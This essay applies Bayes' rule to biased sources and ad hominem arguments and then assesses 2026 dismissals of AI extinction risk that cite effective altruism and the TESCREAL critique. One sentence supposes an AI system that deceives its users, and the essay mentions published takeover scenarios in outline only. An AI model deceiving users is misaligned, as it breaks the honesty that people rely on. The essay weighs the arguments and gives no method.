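The fourth step is to estimate how much a suspect source should change a belief. A doctor with good evidence that a patient exaggerates, for example, still has to decide how far to believe her, because people who exaggerate also fall ill. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes probabilities, gives a way to make the estimate. Even rough guesses can show whether a critic is claiming too much.

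### An engineer's warning

Suppose an engineer inspects an old dam and warns the town below that it could fail. Before her warning, the townspeople thought there was a 10% chance that the dam was dangerous. Statisticians call this starting figure the prior. Suppose also that she has an 80% chance of giving a warning if a dam is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe. All the figures about the dam are invented.

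Among 1,000 towns in the same position, 100 would have a dangerous dam, and the engineer would warn 80 of them. The other 900 would have a safe dam, but she would warn 180 of them too. So 80 of the 260 warned towns, or about 31%, would have a dangerous dam. The warning should raise the townspeople's belief that their dam is dangerous from 10% to about 31%.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The warning is four times as likely if the dam is dangerous as if it is safe (0.8 divided by 0.2), and this number is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule is then:

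odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 4 to 9, or 4 chances in 13, which is again about 31%. The dam is probably still safe, even though the engineer is fairly good at her job, because safe dams are so much more common that most of her warnings are about safe dams.

### Adding a motive

The townspeople now learn that the engineer's firm sells repairs. How much this matters depends on how it affects her chances of giving a warning in each case.

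| The engineer | Chance of a warning if the dam is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is safe | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no motive to mislead | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | About 31% |
| Warns nearly everyone, to get work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| Wants the work, but warns less often if the dam is safe | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | About 14% |
| Warns mostly when there is no danger | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 | About 4% |

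If she would have warned them anyway, their belief returns to 10% and goes no lower. The 21-point drop only cancels the earlier rise, as an undercutting defeater should, though people who have already heard the warning may mistake the drop for evidence that the dam is safe.

Partial bias is probably the most common case. The firm's business then makes the warning much weaker evidence than it seemed, but the warning is still some evidence.

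The engineer's warning would push the belief below 10% only if she were anti-reliable, meaning more likely to warn about a sound dam than a cracked one. She might be if, for example, a rival town had paid her to frighten people who live below sound dams and reassure those who live below cracked ones. Selling repairs would not normally make her anti-reliable.

Silence from a person with a motive to raise the alarm can also be quite informative. On the same figures, the partly biased engineer says nothing about 10% of dangerous dams and 40% of safe ones, so her silence has a likelihood ratio of one quarter and lowers the belief that the dam is dangerous to just under 3%. The unbiased engineer says nothing about 20% of dangerous dams and 80% of safe ones, which gives the same ratio.

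### When the motive depends on the danger

The calculation so far is correct only if the engineer is equally likely to have a motive whether or not the dam is dangerous. Otherwise, the motive itself is evidence, and the townspeople have to multiply by a second likelihood ratio.

Suppose owners who notice cracks tend to call in repair firms, so that 60% of dangerous dams and 30% of safe ones get an engineer who sells repairs. The fact that this town's engineer sells repairs, which critics use against the warning, is then evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of 2. Even if such engineers are equally likely to warn about safe and dangerous dams, the odds of danger rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or from 10% to about 18%.

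A motive can also be evidence against a claim without making the speaker anti-reliable. A firm with plenty of real repairs to do has little need to invent any, so the engineer may be more likely to be desperate for work when the dam is safe. If she would be desperate in 30% of the cases where the dam is dangerous and 60% of those where it is safe, learning that she is desperate halves the odds of danger. If she would then give the warning whether or not the dam is dangerous, the belief ends up at about 5%. But the critic would need to show that the motive is more common when there is no danger, not just that the speaker has it.

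### How reliability and prior belief combine

Listeners often don't know whether a speaker is biased. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, account for this by including in their model the probability that the speaker is reliable. In the simplest version, a reliable speaker makes a claim if and only if it is true, while an unreliable speaker is equally likely to make or deny it whether or not it is true. Listeners charitably start out almost certain that the speaker is reliable, and an ad hominem argument makes them less certain.

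In the first example, a woman advises a man to invest in her company. He has no opinion beforehand, so his prior is 50%, and trusting her raises it to 99.5%. Someone then tells him that she is a sociopath. If he now thinks there is an even chance that she is reliable, his belief falls to 75%.

In their second example, a doctor tells a patient to give up smoking, and the patient learns that the doctor smokes. The patient was 80% sure that giving up was a good idea before the doctor's advice and 99.9% sure after it. The same loss of trust lowers this only to 92%. Oaksford and Hahn think this is why the attack on the doctor seems fallacious and the attack on the woman seeking investment does not. People already know that smoking is harmful, but most know very little about a stranger's company.

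Doubt about a speaker also limits how much her evidence can raise a listener's belief. If he has a prior of 50% and is 60% sure that she is reliable, nothing she reports can raise his belief above 80%, because she might have reported it whether or not it was true.

The assumption that an unreliable speaker is like a tossed coin suits ignorance better than self-interest, because a salesman tends to recommend his own product whether or not it is good. If the woman in the first example would always recommend her company when unreliable, the investor's belief should fall to 67% instead of 75%. So a charge of bias can reasonably weaken a belief more than a charge of ignorance, even when the listener is equally sure of both.

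Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, apply this approach to Walton's argumentation schemes. They turn the critical questions about an expert into a network of probabilities, with separate entries for her expertise, her trustworthiness, the evidence behind her opinion and what other experts report. They think this improves on the Carneades model, in which a successful objection blocks an argument completely. In their network, a doubtful expert's opinion still provides some evidence, and several weak pieces of evidence can outweigh a strong one. Three partly biased engineers who inspected the dam independently would together raise the townspeople's belief to about 27%, nearly as much as one unbiased engineer would. If two of them had copied the first, it would stay at 14%.

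They also doubt that the burden of proof is the right tool for deciding what to believe. In Carneades, it matters whether the attacker or the speaker has to produce evidence, but someone thinking alone plays both parts. And an irrelevant objection shouldn't shift the burden, so people need a way to judge how strong an objection is before they can say whether the burden has shifted.

Hahn and Hornikx answer the usual complaint about such calculations, that nobody knows where the numbers come from, by pointing out that people have used them in complicated real cases. Joseph Kadane and David Schum reconstructed all the evidence in the trial of Sacco and Vanzetti in this way, and could then see how much their conclusions changed when they altered the probabilities. The same method works on a small scale for the dam. If the engineer warns 90% of towns with dangerous dams and between 45% and 90%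 of towns with safe ones, the probability that the dam is dangerous, given her warning, is between 10% and 18%. People who disagree about how biased she is can still agree that the dam is probably safe and that a second inspection would be worth the money.

### The dispute with rules of discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed a different account of fallacies, pragma-dialectics, which treats a fallacy as a move that breaks a rule of critical discussion. Under the freedom rule, participants may not prevent each other from stating or questioning an opinion. A personal attack at the start of a discussion breaks this rule because it tries to disqualify the speaker before anyone has examined her opinion.

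Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, describes two kinds of legitimate personal attack. One addresses a person's character when that character is itself the subject. The other challenges someone who has offered herself as an authority, since her expertise is then part of her argument.

Garssen's example is a public row between the Dutch journalist Jort Kelder and the lawyer Bram Moszkowicz. Kelder said it was immoral of Moszkowicz to defend a man suspected of killing one of his former clients. This attacked the lawyer, but it was also the opinion Kelder wanted to discuss, so it didn't break the rule. Moszkowicz replied that Kelder was a quizmaster and pseudo-journalist who knew nothing about such matters. Kelder had never claimed legal expertise, and Garssen calls the reply a fallacy.

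Oaksford and Hahn object that a rule about permitted moves can't explain why some personal attacks are stronger than others. They compare two attacks on a politician called Jones. Both say he has no right to moralise about the family, one because he was once seen arguing with his wife and the other because he cheats on her. The second is clearly stronger, though both could occur at the same point in the same discussion. This shows that content matters, but both attacks concern Jones's right to moralise, and neither is much evidence about whether what he says about families is correct.

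A more important difference concerns speakers who don't present themselves as authorities. Wilma, the coal company director, may give her cost figures without citing her position as a reason to trust them. On Garssen's account, Bob may question her expertise only if she has appealed to it. On the Bayesian account, her reliability matters whenever he has to take her word for something, whether or not she asks him to. The Bayesian account is surely better here, because many people who want to be trusted never say so.

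But the freedom rule has a purpose that the calculation doesn't serve. If Bob shouts Wilma down, he will never hear her reasons, and he can't give the right weight to evidence he hasn't heard. Hahn and Hornikx accept that procedural rules help make a discussion fair. They say only that such rules don't determine which side has the stronger arguments at the end. Bob can follow the freedom rule by letting Wilma speak, then use Bayes' rule to decide how much to believe.

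In court, judging testimony accurately can conflict with following the rules of evidence. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, consider jurors who hear about a witness's bad character and are then told to ignore it because it is inadmissible. A juror who only wants to be accurate might want to use the information, but the court may have other reasons for excluding it, such as fairness to the parties.

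### How audiences respond to personal attacks

*The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), an early Dutch experiment on the freedom rule, asked 92 secondary-school pupils to rate how reasonable the replies in 48 short dialogues were, from 1 to 7. In each dialogue, one person gave an opinion with a reason and another replied. The second person used a forbidden kind of personal attack in 36 dialogues and a sound argument in the other 12. In one dialogue, a speaker says that some studies deny that smoking causes cancer, and the other replies that the tobacco industry sponsors his research.

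Van Eemeren, Garssen and Bert Meuffels reported this research in a 2009 book. According to Oaksford and Hahn's summary, people judged all the forbidden attacks less reasonable than the permitted replies. They judged direct insults most harshly, followed by charges of bias and then accusations of inconsistency. They also judged attacks more harshly in scientific discussions than in political or domestic ones. Garssen says further tests ruled out the explanation that people were objecting only to rudeness.

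Oaksford and Hahn quote average scores of 3.29 for direct attacks in domestic conversations and 4.19, slightly above the middle of the scale, for charges of bias in political debates. So people didn't regard every attack that breaks the rule as clearly unreasonable. The 1998 experiment may also have made charges of bias look worse than they usually do, because the pupils were instructed to assume that both speakers were telling the truth, which left little reason to doubt the first speaker's honesty.

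People can judge a reply unreasonable and still be swayed by it. Oaksford and Hahn therefore asked 32 psychology students how convincing such attacks were, using 16 dialogues adapted from the Dutch ones. In one, a person thinks Ford cars may drive better after hearing someone praise them, and a friend replies that the speaker knows nothing about cars. The students rated how convinced the person should be after the attack, and later how convinced he had been before it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.50 for before the attack and 0.37 for after it. Attacks that broke the freedom rule had about the same effect as one that didn't, in which a researcher boasts of her integrity and someone replies that she has twice been caught tampering with her results.

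Oaksford and Hahn's model accounted for 96% of the variation in the average ratings, but this is less impressive than it sounds because there were only eight averages, and they chose four of the model's values to fit them. They also used only one topic for each type of attack, and they say the question needs more experiments.

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, ran a larger study of attacks on scientists. They gave 439 American college students a series of unfamiliar scientific claims, such as one by a Dr Martinez that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Each student saw six claims alone and six with an added criticism, such as that Martinez's study had no control group or that the powder's manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for over eight years. The students rated each claim from 1 (strongly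 favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), with instructions to judge the truth of the claim rather than the scientist. Barnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states.

The table gives the average change in support for a claim when a criticism accompanied it.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study was flawed | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist made up data for this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
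| The scientist made up data for an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Other researchers considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

In both experiments, the first four criticisms clearly reduced support, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The last two had no significant effect.

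Readers had good reason to react to the conflict of interest. They knew nothing about the foot powder except what Martinez had said, so his reliability mattered a great deal. But they reacted about as strongly to a consulting fee as to fraud, which is harder to justify and means they made too much of the fee or too little of the fraud. A scientist who made up his data could have reported success whether or not the powder worked, so his report is almost no evidence that it did. A paid consultant may have run an honest trial, and researchers can measure how much such payments change results.

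They also seem to have given too little weight to incompetence, since a sloppy researcher's results are less likely to be right. Oaksford and Hahn found a hint of the same pattern. Saying that someone knew nothing about cars lowered belief less than the other attacks did, but the difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Barnes and colleagues suggest that attacks on honesty may work better than attacks on ability. They contrast their result with a study in which scientists said a researcher's methods mattered much more to credibility than the source of funding.

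Neither experiment shows whether people commit the genetic fallacy. To find out, a researcher would need to measure how strongly people believed a claim before anyone endorsed it, and then see whether attacking the endorser lowered their belief below that level. Oaksford and Hahn inferred the starting level from their model instead of measuring it. Barnes and colleagues compared each attack with a condition in which the same scientist made the same claim and was not attacked, so their readers may only have withdrawn the trust they had placed in him.

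### When other evidence makes the origin unimportant

Yudkowsky and Boudry both hold that a belief's origin matters less when there is strong independent evidence. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky says that experiments have established the ring structure of benzene so firmly that Kekulé's dream no longer matters. The structure would be just as well established if the idea had come from randomly generated computer images or a fraudulent spiritualist. On the Blog of the APA, Boudry says that once someone has the proof that there is no largest prime number, it makes no difference whether he was drunk when he came to believe it or had a bet on it.

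Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose that before any tests, chemists gave an idea from a dream a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and an idea from a respected theory a 1 in 10 chance. Suppose experiments on each idea then produced results a million times more likely if the idea was right than if it was wrong. The first idea would now have a probability of about 99.9% and the second about 99.999%. The second was a hundred times as probable before the experiments, but the remaining difference is too small to matter. These numbers are invented too, and chemists did not necessarily think Kekulé's idea so unlikely.

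However, a little independent evidence can make the source matter more. In the case of the engineer with no known motive, the townspeople might also have readings from instruments in the dam. The table shows how far their belief would fall if they then learned that she would have warned them anyway.

| Likelihood ratio of the readings | Belief while they trust the warning | Belief once they discount it | Fall in percentage points |
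|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no use) | 31% | 10% | 21 |
| 10 | 82% | 53% | 29 |
| 100 | 98% | 92% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.1% | Less than 1 |

The warning multiplies the odds by four in every row. The probability changes most when the other evidence leaves the question fairly open, and very little when that evidence has nearly settled it. The rule that origins matter less as evidence grows is therefore true only once the evidence is strong. Boudry's demand for a "rock-solid" justification is too strict as a test of whether origin matters at all, but it describes well when people can safely ignore a belief's origin.

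Other evidence can also make a source unimportant by replacing it. Hahn and Hornikx give the example of an expert's qualifications, which stop mattering once people have established her expertise in another way. Likewise, if the townspeople obtain all the engineer's measurements, know they are accurate and can interpret them as well as she can, her motive no longer matters.

Discrediting a belief's source can leave very little reason to hold the belief if there is no independent evidence for it. Boudry discusses people who think that spirits spell out messages on a Ouija board. Psychologists explain the messages by tiny muscle movements that participants make without noticing. Boudry asks whether anyone would really deny that this explanation makes ghosts less likely. If the movements would produce such messages whether or not ghosts existed, the explanation makes ghosts less likely than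 they seemed during the séance, but no less likely than before it. Most people had little reason to believe in ghosts before the séance, so they can go back to disbelieving.

Revising a belief after its source is discredited is harder than doing the arithmetic. Yudkowsky thinks people tend to keep ideas after rejecting their source because they keep finding support for what they already believe. He advises them to reconsider everything they learned from a discredited source, without assuming that the opposite is true. One reader of his essay described a close friend who turned out to be a compulsive liar. The reader had remembered some of the friend's claims as facts, forgotten their source and repeated them, with embarrassing results. The reader now tries to say where a claim came from when passing it on.

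## Dismissals of AI risk that cite the arguers' movements

A movement, like a person, can be a discredited source, and in September 2026 many American commentators began to treat effective altruism as one. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). It then emerged that Coxon had spent formative years among London's rationalists, whose movement is devoted to better reasoning and overlaps with effective altruism.

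The invented critic said that the idea "comes from effective altruists" and that "we can ignore it." Many real critics soon made similar arguments, and much of what they said was cruder than an academic critique that had appeared two years earlier.

### What Gebru and Torres argue

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. They trace the goal to seven ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to give people much longer lives and greater abilities. Longtermists think influencing the far future is a key moral priority.

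*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's history. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton proposed to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. This first wave of eugenics declined in the 1970s. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres connect the two waves through transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed. They say that because the other TESCREAL ideologies are closely tied to transhumanism, all of them "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics".

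Besides tracing the movements' ancestry, they argue that many people belong to several of these movements at once, that leading members have made discriminatory remarks, and that the movements' preoccupation with IQ comes from the early eugenicists. They think these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, although many people working on AGI don't hold them.

Gebru and Torres's practical argument is that a system meant to do anything has no defined use, so nobody can design tests to show what it is safe for. They also argue that building it takes enormous amounts of energy and data, and that the resulting harms fall mostly on marginalised groups. In their view, companies that describe this work as protecting humanity from extinction can call themselves safety organisations while releasing unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for them. Gebru and Torres recommend building well-defined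 systems for particular purposes instead.

According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres don't conclude from any of this that AI could not cause human extinction. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the "normative framework" behind much of the push for AGI to eugenics, which is a claim about what people value. Their point about testing fits the argument for AI risk rather well, because if nobody can test a general system properly, its developers are more likely to miss a goal they didn't intend.

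### Checking the history

The link between transhumanism and eugenics is real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. At a symposium in 1962, he warned that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", or making the human stock worse. Globaia, which has published a guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, dates his first use of the word "transhumanism" to 1957, and the magazine Seen & Unseen dates it to 1951, but the difference doesn't affect the critique.

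The link is weaker for later movements. Globaia dates the transhumanist movement itself to the late 1980s, a generation after Huxley. Effective altruism has another source. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer recalls that the Oxford students who founded it were trying to apply his 1972 essay on famine and the duty to give. Most movements have several sources, and a critic who picks one should explain why it accounts for what members believe now.

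James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object to the label "TESCREAL." In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), they say that its users treat complicated and varied philosophies as a single thing and blame a cabal of Silicon Valley elites for spreading it. They prefer a left-wing futurism that corrects these philosophies' faults, and they returned to this theme on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, also questions whether the label is informative.

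Defenders of the label answer that the overlaps are obvious. Most of the seven names would fit both Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also discusses raising human intelligence through genetic selection, which looks like a kind of eugenics even if parents rather than governments do the selecting.

The defenders are right that the movements overlap, and the overlaps don't require a conspiracy, since people with similar interests read the same books and become friends. Hughes and Sennesh overreach when they call this style of analysis "always a misleading way to understand the world", because a single real conspiracy would refute that. But the overlaps don't show that every member of one movement accepts the ideas of the other six, and Gebru and Torres don't claim otherwise.

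### What would link eugenics to a mistake about AI

Even if every step of the history is correct, a critic who concludes that AI could not cause extinction still needs a premise that connects eugenics with errors about AI. That premise can't be "ideas that descend from eugenicists are false," because Galton himself developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and researchers use both to measure racial bias. Effective altruists also pay for bed nets to prevent malaria, and Huxley's opinions don't affect how well the nets work.

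The most promising link is the idea of intelligence. Early eugenicists tended to treat intelligence as a single quantity that some people have more of than others. If that idea is confused, so is the argument that AI will pass humans on the same scale and that everything else follows. The history is therefore a good reason to examine this premise. Defenders of the argument for AI risk can reply without using the word "intelligence", by claiming only that systems may surpass people at science, engineering, persuasion and strategy, each of which can be tested separately.

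The critic also has to explain why people with the same intellectual roots reach opposite conclusions about risk. Effective accelerationists want to develop AI as fast as possible, yet Torres finds their vision of the future "more or less identical" to that of effective altruists. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* likewise finds members of these movements both building AI and warning about it. Since the same ideology leads some people to fear AI and others to speed up its development, it can't by itself explain the fear.

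### How Torres argues about extinction

Torres's argument that AI is unlikely to kill everyone hardly relies on where the belief in AI risk came from. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* distinguishes two meanings of "existential risk". The first, which Torres calls canonical, is anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its long-term potential, which longtermists often take to include colonising space and creating vast numbers of digital people. Torres rejects this idea, arguing that the supposed utopia is unappealing and would leave most people out. The second, colloquial meaning is the death of everyone on Earth. Torres says that everybody should care about that, but that nobody has given a plausible account of how AI would do it.

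The published scenarios do sound strange. Bostrom has imagined tiny factories all over the world producing nerve gas at once, and Yudkowsky has imagined artificial bacteria that hide in people's blood and kill them all at the same time. Torres asks for extraordinary evidence and finds none. One reply is that people can't expect to foresee the methods of something far cleverer than they are. Torres answers that if the AI's powers are beyond understanding, nobody can say that it would kill people either. Another reply is that even a tiny chance of extinction matters because so much is at stake. Torres says that by that reasoning, people should stop sneezing if told that a sneeze might blow up the universe.

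The demand for evidence is fair, though a detailed scenario may be the wrong evidence to ask for. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't say which moves will beat him, but he has good reason to expect to lose, because he knows how such games go and that the grandmaster wants to win. Nobody has a similar record for AI that surpasses people at everything, and people dispute whether such an AI would want anything harmful. Torres's objection therefore weakens confident predictions of doom more than it weakens the claim that AI may cause a catastrophe.

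Torres has also held the other view. In an earlier article, which Tangermann reports in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, Torres warned that a superintelligent AI could wipe people out and urged governments to slow research if researchers wouldn't. Torres was already a critic of longtermism at the time, so one can think badly of the movement and still believe in the danger. Changing one's mind about the danger takes some further argument.

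### The dismissals of September 2026

Few of the people who attacked effective altruism in 2026 made this much effort. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) collects several examples. Others come from radio and newsletters. The broadcaster Erick Erickson spoke of a "utilitarian cult now running AI safety" in *The Resurgent Doomers*, and Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* calls the movement a "secular cult". The table applies the first tests to four of these examples.

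| Dismissal | Apparent conclusion | Is the origin accurate? | What might link it to error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump: people who warn about AI are the same ones who warned about climate change | The danger is a hoax | Mostly not | A record of false alarms |
| The *New York Post*: a prominent AI critic's partner is a sex writer | People shouldn't trust him | Probably | Nothing |
| Erickson: a "utilitarian cult" runs AI safety | The alarm is unfounded | It exaggerates | Evidence that utilitarians misjudge technology |
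| The Pentagon: "Americanism, not effective altruism" | None that anyone could test | It cites no origin for the belief | Nothing |

Only Trump's dismissal even sketches a connection between the arguers' movement and the truth of their claims. It has the form of an argument from an anti-reliable source, since he claims that these people's warnings turn out to be false. But the climate has warmed much as scientists predicted, and few of them ever said that the world would be "extinguished". The people warning about AI are also not the same people who warned about the climate. Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Even if some activists had wrongly predicted the end of the world, this would only make their word about AI less valuable.

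The man in the *Post* story is Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The newspaper barely discussed his work. His book sets out reasons that anyone can read and criticise, and who he dates has no bearing on them. Even if he were asking people to take his word, his dating life would hardly matter more, because a sexually unconventional life isn't evidence of dishonesty or bad judgement about computers.

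Erickson's remark is harder to assess because he also gave other arguments, including a comparison with past fears about nuclear power. People can check that comparison by looking at whether the two technologies are alike. The word "cult" suggests that members would believe their leaders whatever the evidence, which is relevant, but he would have to show that this happens in AI safety. People in the movement publicly disagree about how likely extinction is and whether to work for AI companies at all, which makes it look rather unlike a cult.

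Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has spoken of "extinction, death-cult-like philosophies" and a coordinated campaign to frighten people. If there is a campaign, its members' statements are less independent than they look, so a listener shouldn't count fifty of them as fifty separate warnings. But coordination doesn't show that the warnings are false, since people also coordinate campaigns for true claims, such as that smoking causes cancer.

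Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* takes a more careful position, which goes about as far as the movement's reputation can justify. Its author finds the popular versions of these philosophies absurd, and it gives him "a lot of pause" that so many people who fear AI hold them. But he adds that no one can conclude from this that "AI is fine".

Sceptics also have better arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues the reasons that speakers on each side give. Some sceptics say that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change are more credible threats. Others say that the AI scenarios rely on unknown mechanisms, or that the danger is so distant that future people will be better placed to deal with it. Somebody who has never heard of effective altruism could assess these claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential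 Risk* (2025) finds that hardly any scholarly work develops the sceptical case rigorously, although the media cover it widely. This may be one reason why so much of the public argument is about people rather than the risk itself.

### Defences that rely on origins too

Some defenders of effective altruism respond to attacks on the movement's origins by citing the good it has done. Singer points out that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which estimates that the money will save over 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to someone who says that effective altruists don't care about people. But it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, since people can be kind and sensible about malaria and still be wrong about computers. Huxley's eugenics likewise isn't evidence that AI is safe.

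The post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, by another defender, uses the critics' method against them by tracing what Gebru and Torres say about utopia and apocalypse to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. Their language may come from there, but tracing their arguments to theologians doesn't refute them any more than tracing arguments for AI risk to eugenicists refutes those. Gebru and Torres could still be right about Huxley and about the difficulty of testing general systems, and a reader can check both claims without knowing any theology.

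The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* handles the main question better. It calls effective altruism the White House's "boogeyman" but doesn't ask readers to trust the movement. It argues that people should challenge the claims of a company preparing to go public, and that the warnings still "cannot be dismissed out of hand".

### Values as hidden premises

A person's movement matters more when her conclusion depends on values she hasn't mentioned. "AI could kill everyone" is a claim about what may happen, but "Preventing this matters more than anything else" also depends on how bad extinction would be, and people in different movements make different assumptions about that.

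Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes two kinds of view about why extinction would be bad. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short. Torres shares the "equivalence views", on which nothing else would make it bad, so extinction would not be bad at all if it resulted from everyone freely choosing not to have children. On further-loss views, the absence of people afterwards is bad as well. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that killing the last 1% of humanity would be far worse than killing the first 99%, because it would also destroy the whole future. Some longtermists estimate that this future could contain 10^58 people, most of them digital.

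Counting future lives can greatly change how much risk of war seems justified to stop AI. Yudkowsky has written that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop the development of dangerous AI. Torres mentions an estimate that about three billion people would survive a war between the United States and Russia, so roughly five of the world's eight billion would die. If only the deaths of people alive today count, choosing a certain war over AI makes sense only if AI would otherwise have more than a five in eight chance (about 63%) of killing everyone. If 10^58 future lives count too, and the survivors of a war could rebuild, even a tiny chance of extinction from AI would justify choosing the war.

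A listener who disagrees about future people is therefore right to ask whether a policy depends on counting them. She may find that it doesn't. A 1% chance that AI kills eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which is a good reason to spend money on safety even if nobody unborn counts. But she would reject the war, along with some of the comparisons DataRepublican objects to in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, such as spending a billion dollars on preventing a future AI catastrophe rather than on malaria.

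Many people who fear AI don't hold these values anyway. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, David Wood reports that in his experience longtermist ideas persuade only a small and rather intellectual minority, and don't guide technologists' daily decisions. The case for longtermism may also depend on the arguments for AI risk, rather than the reverse. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that longtermists often support their view by stressing existential risks, and many of them name AI as the largest. If the arguments for AI risk fail, the case for longtermism gets weaker, but rejecting longtermism doesn't make an AI that would kill everyone any less likely.

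Values can also affect which dangers people look for. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the claim about eugenics, but its more important complaint is that AI companies' rules for when they must act leave out harms to Black people. Readers can check this by reading the rules. If it is true, the companies should cover those harms in their rules, whatever they conclude about extinction.

### Who goes into AI safety

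A movement's influence on its members' careers also affects how strongly their agreement counts as evidence. Most homeopaths think homeopathy works, but people who think it is nonsense rarely train as homeopaths. Similarly, people who think AI could be catastrophic are much more likely than others to choose a career in AI safety. *Whose Safety?* describes the field as a community with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping funding, which would make its members even more alike.

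Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that 95% of AI safety researchers would believe in the danger if it were real, and 90% would believe in it if it weren't, because doubters go elsewhere. One such researcher's belief then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so it should raise a listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 10.5%. If the figures for computer scientists in general were 60% and 30%, one computer scientist's belief should raise that estimate from 10% to about 18%.

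Selection is therefore a rival explanation of the experts' agreement, of the kind that Klement's self-referential abduction has to beat. Someone who says "so many experts are worried, so they must have found something" has to consider that the experts may have been worried before they became experts. But selection doesn't weaken anything the experts can demonstrate, such as that a particular system deceives its users.

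Selection also affects the other side. People who expect AI to be disastrous may well refuse to build it, so those who do build it will tend to be less worried about the danger than computer scientists who had no reason to choose either way. Confidence among engineers at AI companies, like worry among safety researchers, is partly a result of who chooses those jobs.

### Witnesses from outside the movements

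Some people outside these movements also worry about AI, so membership can't fully explain the worry. Singer notes that Alan Turing warned about intelligent machines in the 1950s, decades before effective altruism existed. The invented critic's claim that the worry "comes from effective altruists" is therefore false.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are more useful witnesses because they know modern AI. Both did much of the early work on the neural networks that today's systems use, and neither came to AI through the movements in question. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, in The New York Times, reports that Bengio worried in 2024 that an AI might engineer a pathogen to eliminate humanity, and that he had trouble sleeping because of it. Axios mentions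 Elon Musk and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, alongside Hinton, but Musk and Amodei are poor tests of the rival explanation because Gebru and Torres count Musk among the bundle's adherents and the *New York Post* has linked Amodei to effective altruism.

Torres regrets that Hinton and Bengio have joined what Torres calls a bandwagon, which implies that they are repeating other people's opinions. This is partly true. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published their arguments years earlier, and Hinton and Bengio have known each other for decades and went public with their worries within months of each other. It would therefore be a mistake to count their agreement as two independent discoveries of the danger.

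But getting an argument from someone else is different from accepting it on their word. An engineer who reads a colleague's calculation and finds it correct adds evidence that it is correct, because she would have objected if she had found a mistake. Hinton has given a technical reason of his own, that many copies of a digital system can share what each one learns, which human brains can't do. His agreement is stronger evidence for the argument than if he had only repeated it, though weaker than if he had discovered it independently.

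Their authority still can't settle the matter, because equally eminent people disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, thinks talk of existential risk is ridiculous. A listener who relies on Hinton's reputation has no good reason to ignore LeCun's, and would do better to compare their arguments.

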